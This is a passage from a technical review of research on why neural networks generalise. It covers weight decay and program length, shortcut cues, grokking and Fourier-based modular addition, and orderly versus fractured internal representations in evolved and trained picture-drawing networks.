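| 10 | 13.2 | 23.0 |

In a network with many layers, a penalty on squared weights depends less on how strong each direction is and more on how many directions there are. It therefore comes close to penalising rank, although the loss has no explicit rank term.

Gradient descent can also lower the rank without a penalty. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes work on linear networks that start with very small weights, in which gradient descent builds up the solution greedily from low rank. It also cites constructed examples in which the rank falls while the size of the solution grows without limit, so a preference for small weights can't always explain a preference for low rank. There is much less work on rank in nonlinear networks. Low rank is also not always an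 advantage, since networks with higher effective rank were more robust to added noise in the experiments of *The Grokked Illusion*.

### Small weights and short programs

If small weights corresponded to short programs, weight decay would favour simplicity in the most general sense. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a version of this correspondence for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and gain a new memory position each time. With enough steps, such a network can run any program. The proof requires every weight to be a multiple of a fixed number δ, as in a computer that stores numbers with limited precision.

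Take all the looped transformers that compute a function *f*, and find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The theorem gives its size:

smallest Σ*w*² / δ² ~ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*).

Here *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for *f*, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K*(*f*) grows.

The proof works in both directions. To turn a network into a program, Musat lists its nonzero weights and their positions. With *N* such weights, each position takes about log₂ *N* bits, so the list takes about *N* log₂ *N* bits. A network whose weights are small in total can't have many nonzero ones, because each adds at least δ² to that total, so its program is short. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. A small circuit reads the pattern, and another circuit of fixed size runs the program.

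For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest nonzero size. But the formula is exact only in the limit, and the construction in the proof approaches that limit slowly, using about 375,000 such weights for a million-bit program.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so by the theorem it indirectly rewards short programs. Musat shows that if training found the best trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, the trained network would compress the data almost as well as any program could. The penalty must be the right strength for the task, and the result again holds only as the task becomes more complex.

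Real training isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off, and Musat proves nothing about the path gradient descent takes. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers, though Musat cites related results for some of them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, weight decay made almost no difference to accuracy on true labels, so it cannot be the main reason those networks generalised. Weight decay matters more in grokking, where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data.

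The theorem does not extend to random weights either. As Musat's looped networks with independent random weights get larger, either almost none of them have small weights or almost all of them never produce any output. So nobody has shown that random weights favour short programs in these networks the way Valle Pérez and colleagues observed in small ordinary networks.

### Simple in which language?

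Description length depends on the language of description. In the example with numbers from 0 to 18, the rule

*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

also returns 4, 8 and 11 for 4, 8 and 11, but it returns 9 for 0. It looks contrived because ordinary algebra takes longer to write it than to write *x*. A language with a one-letter name for the longer rule would reverse the order. Changing the language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. That amount stops mattering for very long programs, which is why Musat's limit doesn't depend on the language. With a limited set of examples, it can decide which rule comes out as simplest.

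Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can be redescribed as a preference for short codes, by giving shorter codes to whatever the learner already favours. "Networks favour simple functions" would then be true of every network and therefore uninformative.

The experiments avoid this objection because the researchers measured simplicity independently of the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, and all were related to the function's probability under random weights. However, the measures disagreed about some functions, and nobody knows which best captures the regularities of real data. The researchers found that networks favour functions that also have short descriptions as formulas or under common compressors.

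Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and propose to measure it against everything the learner already has, which they call its "information vantage point". For example, one can specify *Hamlet* by its full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it or, to somebody who knows the play, its title. The researchers favour programs that are short given the learner's information. They prove that an ideal learner of this kind, which no computer could run exactly, can do worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

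They argue that experience can't supply the starting preference, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem. They imagine a population of creatures that survive only by returning the right number each day. If every possible function is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

### Does simplicity explain success?

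In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) question whether a preference for simple functions explains why networks do well on new data. They use "benign interpolation" to describe the phenomenon in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where a network fits its training data perfectly and still generalises. "Occam's razor" is the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

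The theorems in classical learning theory that seem to support Occam's razor depend on how flexible a whole set of functions is, not on how simple its members are. For example, there are 361 functions of the form *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ on the numbers from 0 to 18. A learner limited to such a small set is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, so if it fits them, it will probably do well on new ones. The same guarantee applies to the 361 functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, though each of them looks more complicated. Conversely, the curves sin(α*x*) have only one adjustable number but form a very flexible set, because they can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on suitably chosen sets of points of any size.

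Networks that can memorise random labels are too flexible for these guarantees. According to the newer explanations, a network learns a simple function from the many that fit the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to success on new data in the same general way. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" makes an unproved assumption look like an established principle.

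Musat's paper contains what might look like the missing theorem. If a looped network fits *n* examples perfectly, its error rate on new ones is probably below about

(*N* log₂ *N* + *CN*) / *n*,

where *N* is the sum of its squared weights in units of δ² and *C* is a constant. Sterkenburg and colleagues' answer to similar bounds applies here too. Such a bound is useful only if some network with a small *N* fits the data, and the mathematics can't guarantee that. For a long list of random labels, there will be no such network.

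Mingard and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They credit networks' success to simplicity bias together with structured data, and their own networks failed on complex targets. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. It remains unexplained why the problems people care about have the kind of simple answers that networks favour.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the world is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns to find. A third is that the right preference varies from field to field. They cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that networks made of standard units have a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. This evidence favours the third reply, since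 it suggests that a simplicity bias can explain success on images without being a general law of learning.

### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A simple rule can fit the data and still be wrong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems such as vision took millions of years of evolution to solve and puzzled engineers for decades, so they are unlikely to have trivial solutions. If a very simple network appears to solve one, it has probably found a shortcut.

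Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a learner will take the shortcut. They start from the message between sender and receiver, but now the sender must transmit the rule as well as the data. The total cost is

bits to describe the rule + *N* × bits per label,

where *N* is the number of training examples. The rule costs the same however many examples there are, while the cost of an inaccurate rule grows with every example.

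This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. Suppose the labels on a set of handwritten digits depend on the digit's shape, but colour also predicts them fairly well. Each picture also has a small watermark that shows which collection it came from, and shape and watermark together predict the labels best. The last three columns give the total number of bits.

| Rule uses | Bits for the rule | Bits per label | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 200,000 examples |
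|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 100,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 41,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,100 | 11,000 | 30,000 |

Colour gives the shortest message up to 3,000 examples, shape from 3,000 to 90,000, and the watermarks beyond that. More data first moves the learner from a simple, unreliable cue to a more complex, reliable one, and then to an even more complex cue that will fail on pictures from a new collection.

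The researchers tested this on real networks, using pictures of this kind and asking whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. They trained fresh networks on datasets of many sizes, then shuffled one cue at a time across the test pictures to measure how much accuracy fell. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones. In another, they shifted from shape to the watermarks as the datasets grew. When colour was less reliable, the switch from colour to shape happened at a smaller dataset size.

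Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The observed switches were more gradual than the predicted ones because a network near the switching point can partly rely on both cues.

The agreement partly follows from how simplicity was measured. To estimate the description length of a rule, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative, and added up the extra loss on unseen examples before the networks had mastered the rule. A "simple" rule is therefore one that such networks learn from few examples, so it isn't surprising that they rely on it when they have few examples. The theory also correctly predicted how many examples it takes for networks to rely on a different rule instead, which is harder. However, the pictures were artificial, and the theory treats the cues as separate, although real cues overlap.

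Because of the second switch, the usual remedy of collecting more data may not help. More X-rays from the same few hospitals could train a network to recognise the hospitals better. X-rays from many different hospitals are more useful, because a cue that works in only some of them leaves more errors. Marty and colleagues say more generally that more varied training data should make the switch from a shortcut to a reliable cue happen earlier.

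### Simple does not mean causal

In these experiments, only shape determined what the digit was. Colour was simpler than shape and the watermarks were more complex, so neither favouring simplicity nor avoiding it would reliably pick out the cause.

Even a learner that always found the shortest description would sometimes have no reason to prefer the true causal model. For the coins X and Y, "toss X, then copy it to Y with one mistake in ten" is as long as the same sentence with X and Y swapped.

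A bias towards short descriptions can favour the causal model when the data come from varied circumstances. It favoured Newton's law for the real moons and planets that Lemos and colleagues studied, but for Vafa and colleagues' simulated planets, the same bias does little to favour that law over Kepler's ellipses.

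## Why do some networks memorise first and find the rule later?

Marty and colleagues' networks learned different rules when they had more data. A network can also change its rule when it trains for longer on the same data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers that learned arithmetic. The networks memorised their training examples, did no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly got almost all of them right.

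One of their tasks was division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 96 + 3 is 2. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 on this clock. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and the symbols themselves don't show that 49 comes after 48.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with weight decay, training a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In one run, it got at least 99 percent of the training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, so anyone who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that it could only memorise. Accuracy on those problems reached 99 percent after about 79,000 steps.

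### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns in such a case. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. From its weights, they recovered this method:

1. Place each number on a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, and store the sine and cosine of that angle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is called the frequency.
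2. Combine the two numbers with the school identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. Give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer.
4. Do this for a few frequencies and add up the scores.

For modulus 7, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the answer is 1. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4, which is the position of 1. The first identity gives the same result:

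(−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62,

which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
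| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

1 scores highest at every frequency, but the wrong answers that come close differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores widens 1's lead. Using several frequencies matters more with larger moduli. With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

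A lookup table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits. The circles need ten numbers for each input, a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies. That makes 1,130 numbers, and a short formula generates them all. The table grows with the square of the modulus, while the list of sines and cosines grows only in proportion to it. With modulus 7, the table has 49 entries, so using the circles instead saves little.

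The network's file still contains roughly 226,000 weights, more than enough to store the whole table. The network is simple in the function it computes and in the regular pattern of its weights. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found that wider networks learn several copies of each frequency, shifted by different amounts, rather than more kinds of feature. These shifted copies make the unwanted waves cancel better.

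### Testing the circles

Nanda and colleagues then tested their account by intervening inside the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70 percent. They also found ten directions in the activity of the last hidden layer, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

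Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can match a network to any algorithm. That is a minor worry here, because the sines and cosines are fixed functions and the researchers chose only which five frequencies to keep. The evidence that this network adds on circles is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets.

Other networks use the circles differently. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden units on modulus 23. Each unit ended up with one frequency, and together the units covered all eleven. The random starting weights largely determined which frequency each unit ended up with. It was usually one that started out strong and whose input and output weights were already nearly aligned.

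### Slow growth before a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered, they removed them from copies of the network saved earlier in training and measured each copy's loss on the training examples. If the network had only memorised those examples, removing the frequencies should have made little difference.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, removing the frequencies made little difference. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, but removing the frequencies did more and more damage. The network was gradually switching to the circles for examples it had already memorised. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what remained of the memorised solution and its weights shrank sharply.

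Accuracy can jump even when the network changes smoothly, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the right answer overtakes its closest rival at about the same time on many new examples, accuracy rises steeply even though the scores change slowly.

These measures do not give developers an early warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

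### Did training reward the rule?

Their network trained with weight decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this penalty is what makes the rule win. They write the total loss as

prediction loss + (α/2) × Σ*w*²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. After a network has every training answer right, it can still lower the prediction loss by making its scores larger, and hence its probabilities more confident. That usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. The best solution is therefore the one that gets large scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call the most efficient.

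Memorising becomes less efficient with every extra example because each needs its own adjustment, while a rule that already covers the new example stays as efficient as before. Above some critical number of examples, the rule is the more efficient solution. The network still memorises first because gradient descent builds the rule more slowly.

This theory predicted two effects that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. If a network has found the rule and then continues training on too few examples, it should go back to memorising, even though it sees nothing new. If the number of examples is near the critical number, a network should end up with a mixture of the two solutions. They observed both effects. In one case of the second, a network's accuracy on new examples rose late in training, but only to 83 percent. Because the theory predicted these effects before they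 were known, they support it much more strongly than if it had been fitted to them afterwards.

Weight decay therefore indirectly rewards economy in these tasks, because the rule needs less weight than memorisation. Sheppard and colleagues' transformers also generalised much faster with it, taking a median of 98,000 steps across eight runs, compared with 1,255,000 across eight runs without it.

### Finding the rule without weight decay

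But all eight runs without weight decay generalised, so the penalty can't be necessary. Power and colleagues' best-known run, on the same task, didn't use it either and took close to a million steps to generalise.

In some experiments, networks seem to need weight decay to generalise. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without it or some other aid. Under standard training in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every network with moderate weight decay generalised, and none without it did so within the time allowed. But Sheppard and colleagues' networks took almost 13 times as long to generalise without weight decay, so a failure within a fixed time is weak evidence that a network would never succeed.

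In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues suggested that repeated bursts of weight growth were taking the place of the penalty. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Late in training, the weights in the last layer grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the growth levelled off. This cycle often repeated several times, and generalisation came almost exclusively at the start of a cycle. When they raised a constant that damps Adam's steps, both the cycles and the generalisation disappeared.

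This cannot be the general explanation, because Gromov's networks generalised late under plain gradient descent, with no penalty and no Adam. Their weights began to grow at about the time they started to generalise. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also found late generalisation with growing weights, on modular arithmetic and on a simple curve-fitting task. A theory that requires the weights to shrink does not fit these cases.

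### Lazy first, rich later

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay in grokking as a switch from "lazy" to "rich" training that comes only after the network has fitted its training data. In lazy training, the network's outputs change a lot while its internal features stay close to their random starting values. It fits the data by recombining these features, which have little to do with the task. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task.

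They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features barely change and the delay grows. As they made the constant smaller, the delay shrank and eventually disappeared, even in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

This may also explain an earlier result. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked grokking to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights matter because they make training lazy.

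The lazy-to-rich account explains the delay better than it explains why the final solution is simple, since features could change without becoming simpler. One possible reason for the simplicity is that training on the prediction loss implicitly favours some solutions over others. For some networks and losses, mathematicians have proved that continued training slowly increases the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, relative to the size of the weights. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about which networks have the largest margin on modular addition. In a sufficiently wide two-layer network whose units square their input, every unit of the largest-margin solution is a cosine wave of a single frequency.

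The network could therefore learn the circles even while its weights grow, because only the weights' proportions matter. But the theorem concerns the complete addition table, and a network in training sees only part of it. The results about margins also don't cover the networks of Gromov and of Kumar and colleagues, which were trained on squared error. With that loss, raising a score no longer helps once the score reaches its target.

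### Newer evidence on the size of the weights

Rounding errors may explain why some networks fail to generalise without weight decay. As a network's scores grow, these errors can corrupt the step that turns them into probabilities, and learning stops. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that higher precision or a modified version of that step let networks generalise on the usual tasks without any penalty. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores small enough to avoid these errors.

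In the same year, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal relation between the size of the weights and late generalisation as unclear. Researchers had mostly observed the two changing together, but in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) intervened on the size of the weights.

The size of the weights affected how long the networks took to generalise, but it didn't have to reach any particular value. When the researchers let networks train freely with weight decay, generalisation came when the overall size of the weights had fallen to almost the same value each time, within 1 or 2 percent, for a given task and strength of decay. But when they rescaled the weights after every step to hold their size constant, the networks generalised at whatever size the researchers chose. Between 15 percent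 below the value seen in free training and 15 percent above it, each extra 10 percent roughly doubled the wait. The effect changed in networks with a standard component that rescales internal activity, because there the size of the weights no longer sets the size of the outputs.

Pracher and colleagues offer a theory of how weight decay speeds up the change in features. Because the penalty holds the weights back, the network never quite reaches its targets, even when all its training answers are right. For each component of the target, the fraction that remains as error is

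*Dλ* / (Λ + *Dλ*),

where *λ* is the strength of the decay, *D* is the number of layers of weights in a simple network, and Λ measures how strongly the current features support that component. If Λ is 99 times *Dλ*, 1 percent remains. If the two are equal, half does. The largest errors are therefore in whatever the current features capture worst, and they push the network to build better ones.

The theory predicts that doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay should halve the delay, as long as the decay is weak. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this pattern in thousands of small networks, and also found that too much decay prevents generalisation. But they acknowledge that the same timing occurs in linear models with fixed features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already found late generalisation in linear regression. A delay followed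 by a jump therefore doesn't prove that a model has discovered new features. To establish that, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings, as Nanda and colleagues did.

The explanations are partly compatible. Weight decay favours the more efficient solution and helps networks find it sooner, but they can also find it without an explicit penalty. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation that covers all the cases without one.

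### Small networks, exact rules and complete data

These experiments train tiny networks on problems with a finite list of questions. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 questions, and Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the correct answers to almost a third of them. The network accepts only the whole numbers from 0 to 112, so succeeding on new pairs means filling in the missing entries of a fixed table. Medical records and ordinary text, by contrast, contain errors, and nobody can list every case that might come up.

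The delay also depends on the amount of data. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when networks trained on about a quarter of the table, removing another 1 percent of the table lengthened the median time to find the rule by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, a network usually learns the rule about as fast as it fits the examples.

Some exact rules are still too hard for the networks to learn. Power and colleagues' networks never learned *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 percent of the answers. Gromov notes that most possible tables have no rule to find. For modulus 97 there are 97^9,409 possible tables, a number with more than 18,000 digits, and nearly all of them are random.

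Large language models do not necessarily find such a tidy method either. Those that Nikankin and colleagues studied did arithmetic with many rough rules of thumb. A network that adds by representing numbers as points on circles has found an economical rule for combining symbols, but its task involves no causes, so we cannot tell from it whether a network would find the causal model behind real data.

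## Can networks with the same output differ in how orderly they are inside?

The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed was orderly inside as well as correct, but the loss doesn't require such order. Kumar and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied lazy and rich training) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull but differ greatly inside. Gradient descent produced one of them, and visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred the other.

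### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder showed a visitor 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network. The visitor picked one or more favourites, and the site mixed and slightly altered the networks behind them to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding from. They didn't need a goal, so if a picture of an egg began to look like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots. Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

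Each network colours one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y*, distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Running the network on every pixel gives the picture. Researchers can also record any internal unit's value at every pixel to make a second picture, which shows everything that unit does. Nobody can record a language model's units this completely, because the model can't be run on every possible text.

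The units use an unusual mixture of functions, including sines, which repeat, and a bell-shaped curve, 2e^(−*x*²) − 1. The bell curve equals 0.56 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so a unit that applies it to *x* gives the same output at mirror-image points in the left and right halves of the picture. If later units receive *x* only through this unit, their patterns are symmetric too.

### Two skulls

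The evolved networks have irregular wiring, with many connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same calculation. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels, and it produced a skull that looks the same as the original.

In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the end. Different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the patterns are distinct, and the rest are copies that the layered design carries forward. The trained network contains fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull seem to match only in the output layer.

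The researchers call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, and they call the opposite ideal a unified factored representation. The butterfly and the apple, which they compared in the same way, show what the four words mean:

- **Unified:** the evolved butterfly network specifies the wing pattern once and uses it for both wings.
- **Fractured:** the trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately, and the two encodings happen to agree.
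- **Factored:** the evolved apple network keeps the stem apart from the body, so either can change alone.
- **Entangled:** in the trained apple network, a change to the apple's size also alters the stem.

Compression alone does not guarantee order in this sense. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest possible network for the skull might have no separate control for closing an eye, because the picture never shows the eye closed.

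### Changing one weight at a time

To test what the patterns do, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture for each value. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. A weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that mean nothing to a viewer and nearly always breaks the symmetry.

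They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and also published the complete set. They compared the pictures by eye, without a numerical score, but the difference is large enough that this is a minor weakness.

A more serious worry is that the trained network might be orderly in a way that single units don't reveal, because a feature can be spread over many units. A change of coordinates would then reveal it. Kumar and colleagues tried a standard one, principal component analysis, and found the patterns only slightly tidier. They also varied random combinations of weights, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape. Networks made only of standard units were disorderly too.

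### Was the order really unrewarded?

Several features of Picbreeder's search favoured the order that evolved inside its networks. That order might look like unrewarded simplicity because no visitor scored the inside of a network.

The search began with very small networks and only occasionally added units and connections. It also depended on people's taste, and people like regular pictures. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited it. The bell curve and sine functions made such regularities easy to find, but they alone can't explain the contrast between the two skulls, because the trained network had the same functions.

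Breeding probably favored order too. Each new generation consisted of altered copies, so a line of pictures could continue only if some of the copies still looked good enough for visitors to pick. This resembles the test in which researchers vary one weight at a time. Kumar and colleagues make a related claim, that easily adapted networks come to dominate this kind of search. Gradient descent on a fixed picture applies no such pressure, because only the current network's error counts.

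So the procedure selected for order indirectly, although order was not part of any stated objective. Earlier, in 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley had run the same evolutionary algorithm without human visitors, using finished Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Starting small was therefore not enough to keep the networks orderly, and aiming at a fixed target seems to cause some of the disorder, although a network's larger size only hints that it is disorderly.

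### How much the wiring explains

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the order lies in the evolved wiring. They kept that wiring, replaced the other weights with random ones and trained the network by gradient descent. The trained network was partly orderly, with many symmetric patterns inside. Training this way was also fragile. When Kumar and colleagues tried to train the skull network in its original form, before rewriting it in layers, all three attempts got stuck without reproducing the picture.

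Do and colleagues also started with a disorderly trained network. They looked for pairs of units in the same layer with nearly identical patterns, removed one of each pair, retrained the rest and repeated the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetric.

They measured order by nudging each remaining weight and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Removing near-duplicates scored above 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, though its lowest scores were only 0.05 to 0.07. Three standard methods of removing weights scored 0 on all three, even with the same number of weights left, so order evidently depends more on which connections remain than on how many.

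The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and dropped quickly on either side. More complicated pictures tended to need more layers, but the researchers' rule for predicting the best depth has a margin of six layers each way, which is wider than the range over which the score rose and fell.

Their theory of these results is less convincing. They claim that orderly solutions become a smaller share of all solutions as layers get wider, and that at one ideal size almost every solution is orderly, so training has to find one. Their formula contradicts the second claim. For a picture built from seven parts with two inputs each, the ideal size is three layers of 14 units, and by the formula, the orderly share is no more than about 1.6 in a billion. The experiments show that gradient descent can reach some order when the design or the pruning helps, but not that it must.

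### What can one picture show about a large model?

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull image as a small-scale version of everything a large model can do, with each pixel as a question and its colour as the answer. The comparison shows that a network can answer every possible question correctly and still be disorderly inside, so no test of its answers could reveal the disorder.

Large models may not be in this condition, because the skull network differs from them in two ways. It trained on every pixel it would ever meet, so it never had to generalise, and disorder didn't hurt its performance. It also had only one task. In the theorem of Zhang, Chen and Chen on hidden variables, a preference for simplicity can favour a shared representation only when there are several tasks. A language model has a vast number of tasks, and many need the same arithmetic or geography.

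Kumar and colleagues recognize this possibility. They suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to find out whether it eventually develops a single representation of symmetry for all of them, but they leave the experiment to others. Do and colleagues fitted three pictures in one network and found that the order disappeared. That result is discouraging, but three dissimilar pictures are a poor test of what a network would learn from thousands of skulls.

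Large models might plausibly become fractured because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. When a model starts learning calculus, its general arithmetic is not yet good enough to reuse, so it may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus. Schools avoid this by teaching arithmetic first.

As evidence, Kumar and colleagues offer pairs of requests that ought to call on the same skill:

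| Model | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers | Add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese (it answered 10) |
| GPT-4o | Replace every other number in a list | Replace every other word in a sentence |
| GPT-4o | Draw a man's hand with an extra thumb | Draw an ape's hand with an extra thumb |

These examples are weak evidence. The text examples rest on three trials of each request, the models are old, and there are other explanations. Replacing words in a sentence, for instance, conflicts with grammar in a way that replacing numbers does not. GPT-4 already counted the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that GPT-4 might have better coverage of such questions but the same internal disorder. That is possible, but it also means that such examples can't settle the question either way.

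Studies of models' internal activity are more informative, and they have found both order and disorder. The rules of thumb that researchers found in the Othello network and in language models' arithmetic look like fracture. But Sheppard and colleagues list several studies that found smooth, regular patterns in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. The group suggests that models may be orderly on topics that their training data cover well and fractured on topics that appear rarely. If so, the disorder would be worst at the edge of human knowledge, where little text exists.

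### Paying for order

Sheppard's team, which includes Lehman and Stanley from the skull study, made order an explicit part of training. Alongside the main network they train an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes a pattern of activity through a very narrow layer, often just two numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original. The main network has to minimise

task loss + λ × rebuilding error,

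where λ sets how much order counts. A regular pattern survives the squeeze better than an irregular one, so the main network can lower its loss by making its activity more regular.

The researchers rescale the activity to a standard spread before measuring the error, so the main network can't lower the error just by shrinking the activity. They also update the autoencoder only on the examples it already rebuilds best. Otherwise the autoencoder would adapt to the irregular activity, and the pressure on the main network would fade.

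On the Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced networks with visibly more symmetric units than ordinary training did. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. One network had regular patterns but many redundant units. Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as part of fracture, so rewarding regularity doesn't automatically produce a unified representation.

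The numerical evidence comes from division modulo 97, the task on which networks memorise first and generalise much later. The researchers applied the autoencoder to the units or to the attention weights, which set how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. It compressed either one component's values across all problems or a whole layer's values for one problem at a time. The table gives the median number of steps to 99 percent accuracy on new problems. Each entry is based on eight runs, all of which succeeded unless the table notes otherwise.

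| What the autoencoder compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention weight, all problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs) |
| A layer's attention weights, one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
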